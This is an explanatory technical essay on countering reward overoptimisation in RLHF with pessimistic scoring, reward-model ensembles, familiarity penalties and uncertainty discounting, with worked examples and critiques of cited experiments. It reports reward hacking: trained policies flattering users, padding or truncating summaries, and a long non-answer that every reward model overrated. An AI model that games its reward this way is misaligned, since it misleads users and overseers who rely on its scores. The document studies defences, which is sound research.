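*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that choosing the answer with the highest fitted score can fail no matter how many comparisons the developers collect. The proof uses four abstract actions, which can stand for four answers to a question. Each answer may or may not flatter the user, and may or may not include an example. Under the true reward, flattery subtracts 1 point and an example adds 0.1.

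Suppose the developers have 10,000 comparisons. In 9,999 of them, both answers flatter the user and only one includes an example. The remaining comparison is between a flattering answer and a plain one. A rater who follows the formula has a 27 percent chance of picking the flattering answer. Suppose she picks it, and that the weights can lie anywhere between −2 and 2.

The best-fitting weight for flattery is then 2, the highest value allowed, because a higher weight always makes her choice more probable. But she would have picked the flattering answer 12 percent of the time even if the weight were −2, so we can't rule out −2. The weight for examples is estimated from many comparisons and is about 0.10, plus or minus 0.04.

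| Answer | True reward | Best fit | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Example | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Flattery | −1.00 | 2.00 | −2.00 |
| Flattery and example | −0.90 | 2.10 | −1.94 |

A policy that maximises the best-fit reward flatters the user and gives an example, which is one point worse than giving the example alone. This happens 27 percent of the time, so the average loss is at least 0.27 points, and more comparisons between flattering answers would not reduce it. A policy that maximises the lowest plausible reward gives the example without flattery.

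This lowest plausible reward is called a lower confidence bound. Let ŵ be the fitted weights, φ the average features of a policy's answers and v a reference point. The bound is

ŵ · (φ − v) − b × √((φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v))

The matrix Σ records how often and how strongly the compared answers differed in each feature. The factor b shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. If v is the plain answer, the square root is about 1 for the example and 100 for flattery, because only one comparison in 10,000 tested flattery.

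Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times b times the square root for the best policy. The data therefore have to cover the features of the best answer, which is called the coverage condition, but they needn't cover the bad answers. If people did like flattery, the best answer would have a square root of about 100 and the guarantee would be useless. The pessimistic policy would miss the better answer, as it does with the pot of gold. The same bound holds against any other policy, so the pessimistic policy does almost as well as any policy that the data cover well.

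The guarantee also depends on v, because of the zero-point problem. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common features in the data. In this example, that choice favours flattery. Nearly all the compared answers contain flattery, so v would represent a flattering answer, and the uncertainty would fall on answers without it. The answer with flattery and an example would then have a lower bound of 0.06, and the answer with only the example would have −1.94, so pessimistic optimisation would choose the flattering answer.

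These results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters follow the formula. For a reward that is not a weighted sum, such as a neural network's, Zhu and colleagues prove only a weaker bound, with an error term that more data doesn't remove. They note that their algorithm may be impossible to run directly on a neural network, and regard the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a rough substitute.

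### Scores from several reward models

The most common way to estimate uncertainty in a neural network is to train an ensemble, here a group of reward models that differ in their random starting values or the order of their training data. Coste and colleagues compare three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and −2, and all give another answer a 5. Ranking answers by mean score favours the first, 6 to 5. The worst-case rule uses each answer's lowest score, so it favours the second, 5 to −2. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also favours the second, 5 to −2.2, because the first answer's scores have a variance of 16.4. The worst-case rule protects against overrated answers as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate them.

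Taking the minimum across reward models also requires their scores to share a zero point. Comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so each model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the constants with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two answers' scores towards zero.

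### An experiment where ensembles helped

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models and used them to improve a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. In most tests, each reward model had 44 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the training comparisons and scored true quality. In some tests, the researchers reversed 25 percent of the labels because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

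In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules achieved higher final gold scores than a single reward model did on average, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalised scores showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy, because one reward model that badly overrates an answer can raise the mean enough to get that answer chosen.

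Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two pessimistic rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (λ = 0.01). With a single reward model, eliminating it required λ = 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. The pessimistic rules thus let the language model move further from its reference policy before quality suffered.

Five reward models take more compute to run than one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a design that needs less compute, in which three output layers share one network of 1.3 billion parameters. It reports that this design also counteracted the fall in true quality seen with a single reward model. A gold model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the answers.

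Both experiments treated the gold model's scores as the true reward and used them to label the reward models' training data. Apart from random noise, those labels were correct by definition, so neither experiment could reveal errors in human judgement.

### A formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ways of combining scores from one formula. They treat the reward for an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but has to pay for the change:

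pessimistic score = min over Q of [average of r under Q + λ × KL(Q ‖ p)]

The solution takes three steps:

1. Define Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/λ) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(−r/λ) under p. This distribution gives extra weight to low rewards.
2. Rearrange the definition to get r = −λ log(Q*(r)/p(r)) − λ log Z, and put this into the bracket. The bracket becomes λ × KL(Q ‖ Q*) − λ log Z.
3. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. The adversary therefore chooses Q = Q*.

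What remains is

pessimistic score = −λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

where E is the average under p. If λ is very large, changing the distribution is too expensive and the score approaches the mean. If λ is close to zero, the score approaches the lowest possible reward. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of exp(−r/λ) is exp(−μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²)), so the score is exactly

μ − σ²/(2λ)

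This is the variance-penalised rule, with the variance multiplied by 1/(2λ). Suppose answer X has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, and answer Y has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 1, X scores 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 and Y scores 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, so Y ranks higher. With λ = 10, X scores 7.55 and Y scores 5.95, so X ranks higher. The ranking changes at λ = 2.

The shortcut can be very inaccurate when the distribution isn't normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 8 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 6 and the variance is 16.

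| λ | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.05 | 5.20 |
| 1 | −0.39 | −2.00 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −10.00 |

At λ = 0.5, the shortcut gives a score far below that of any reward model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the shortcut as the default for small ensembles, which have too few models to estimate the shape of the distribution well. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71 percent.

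Hahami and colleagues use the same λ for the penalty on the adversary and the KL penalty on the policy. This has some appeal, since a weaker KL penalty then comes with a more pessimistic reward. They acknowledge that the two quantities play different roles and need not be equal, and the results from Coste and colleagues suggest that they shouldn't be. In reinforcement learning, λ = 0.01 worked well, which would make the formula subtract 50 times the variance, but the multiple that worked best in best-of-N sampling was 0.5.

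The derivation also doesn't show that pessimism is the right attitude. Averaging the RLHF objective over the distribution gives the plain mean, whatever the variance. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic formula, from a Bayesian model that treats exp(r/λ) as the probability that an answer is optimal. For a normal distribution, this formula adds σ²/(2λ) to the mean instead of subtracting it, so at λ = 1 answer X would score 12.5. The pessimistic formula subtracts the term because its derivation assumes an adversary, and the reason for assuming one is that the optimiser tends to find errors. The paper reports no experiments that test the formula.

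### Errors that all the reward models share

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising online posts, giving helpful answers, and summarising news articles faithfully.

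On test data like the training data, all 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate. The largest ones on the first task averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked a different answer best out of 16 more than half the time, for both the online posts and the helpful answers. Reward models from the same pretraining run were more alike, but they also tended to overrate each other's top-ranked answers, so several reward models trained from one language model can agree on an answer that they all overrate.

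Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, especially when λ was small. This supports using ensembles, because it shows that disagreement increases as the policy moves toward unfamiliar outputs.

Eisenstein and colleagues judged true quality with a larger reward model trained on the same data. Since it might share the smaller models' errors, they also used Google's PaLM 2, which had not seen those data, to compare answers. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores did worse than taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues explain such results by noting that the minimum discards every score but one.

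No ensemble eliminated reward hacking. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality. Assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, every reward model gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Averages, minimums and variance penalties all fail in that case because no model gave the reply a low score.

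Ensembles that use less compute may be more exposed to this problem because their members share most of one network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA modules, small trainable additions throughout a network, worked better against reward hacking than ensembles that differed only in a final linear layer.

### Choosing cautiously among sampled answers

Pessimism is simple to apply to best-of-N sampling because the language model stays unchanged. Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a method that limits the χ² divergence between the distribution of selected answers and that of ordinary samples. The same divergence appears in the guarantee for correlated proxies. Yu and colleagues reported that the method's performance didn't fall as N grew, but that it usually struggled to beat ordinary best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen N. Still, choosing N well requires some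 measure of true quality, which developers often don't have.

Yu and colleagues object that this method penalises all unusual answers alike, including good ones. Their own method, which they call caution, gives each answer its own penalty:

1. Take the activity in one of the reward model's internal layers as a description of the answer.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict this description on ordinary answers from the language model.
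3. For each new answer, measure the prediction error. A large error suggests an unfamiliar kind of answer.
4. Subtract a multiple of the error from the reward and choose the answer with the highest result.

Yu and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2026. They tested it on answers from the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and measured true quality by whether the final answer was correct. They trained the second network only on GSM8K's school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard contains other reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

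| Problems | Reward model at its best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Caution clearly reduced the damage from a large N. The paper's headline gain of 15.5 percent is relative, and compares caution at its best N with the plain reward model at N = 512. With N = 512 for both, accuracy is 9.6 percentage points higher with caution, a relative gain of 13 percent. Accuracy with caution falls 1.5 points from its peak in the paper's table, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising steadily with N.

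Ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar answer worked best on the two harder sets. The reward model was so unreliable on BigBench-Hard that including its score halved the accuracy. These results support preferring typical answers more than they support using a reward pessimistically.

Familiarity may also partly reflect good formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000 and a correct answer in the right format 976th. Caution moved the wrong answer to 996th and the correct one to first. The wrong answer lacked the required line with the final number, which most of the ordinary answers would have had.

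The versions of the second network that predicted the descriptions most accurately were worse at preventing reward hacking, apparently because they also did well on unfamiliar answers. The choice of description mattered even more. When the network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's internal layer, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent, compared with 81.0 percent for caution.

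### Discounting uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* combines disagreement between models with disagreement between people. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, the agent keeps five estimates of each action's value and receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. It scores an action as

average value / (1 + c × (½ σ_m + ½ σ_h))

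Here σ_m is the standard deviation across the five estimates, σ_h is the standard deviation across the annotators, and c sets the strength of the discount. With c = 2, σ_m = 2 and σ_h = 4, the denominator is 7, so an apparent value of 4 becomes 0.57.

The tests used grids and simulated walking robots, not language models. On the grids, trap cells gave a visible reward but lowered a hidden true reward, which the experimenter used to score the agent. On the smallest grid, the average true return was −4.0 with discounting and −19.8 for a standard agent, and visits to the trap fell from 16.2 to about zero. On the largest grid, discounting reduced visits by about 93 percent, but the actual counts are unclear. One table lists 274 visits with discounting and 4,290 for a standard agent, while another lists 10 and 141.

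These results are less impressive because the experimenter designed the annotators to disagree exactly where the proxy was wrong. One gave steady, accurate ratings, one mildly favoured the traps, and one gave wildly varying ratings at the traps. An agent that discounts disputed rewards was therefore bound to find the traps less attractive, and the tests can't show how it would handle a trap that fooled all three annotators in the same way.

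The formula also stops being pessimistic when values are negative. If an uncertain action has an average value of −10 and the denominator is 7, its score is −1.43. A certain loss of 4 points scores −4, so the agent prefers the larger, uncertain loss. The paper proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for actions with a positive average value.

### Disagreement and ignorance of the true reward

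Disagreement between reward models reflects uncertainty left by the training data and random seeds, but it doesn't show whether the raters were right. Suppose raters tend to prefer confident answers, and a confident but false answer has a true value of 2. Five reward models might score it between 7.9 and 8.1. The variance is less than 0.01, so with λ = 1 the penalty is less than 0.005 points. More comparisons from the same raters would bring the five scores closer together without bringing them closer to 2. The agent in *Active Inverse Reward Design* that wrongly assumed a weighted sum had the same problem.

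Hahami and colleagues stress that the variance helps only if it tracks the reward model's real uncertainty. Standard training treats a choice the same way whether the rater was 51 or 99 percent sure, so they suggest recording degrees of confidence and using a training loss that rewards accurate probabilities. This would improve the estimate of what raters prefer, but confident raters can still be mistaken. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* assumes that the proxy's errors are small wherever the uncertainty is small. Caution instead relies on unfamiliarity, which can miss a familiar kind of error and penalise an excellent answer of a new kind.

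Disagreement between reward models is still useful against errors they don't share. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles helped with reward models of every size they tested, from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. But shared errors also persisted as models grew. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, 3-billion-parameter reward models from the same pretraining run still scored each other's top-rated answers too highly. All these models are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so it is unclear how much an ensemble would help those systems.

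Larger models might share fewer errors because they understand the task better, or they might share more because developers train them on much the same text and ratings. The cost of pretraining makes the second possibility more worrying. The ensembles that worked best in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests needed a separate pretraining run for each member, and pretraining is the most expensive part of building a large model. Developers can save money by building several reward models on the same base, but this removes much of the variety that makes the models' disagreement informative.
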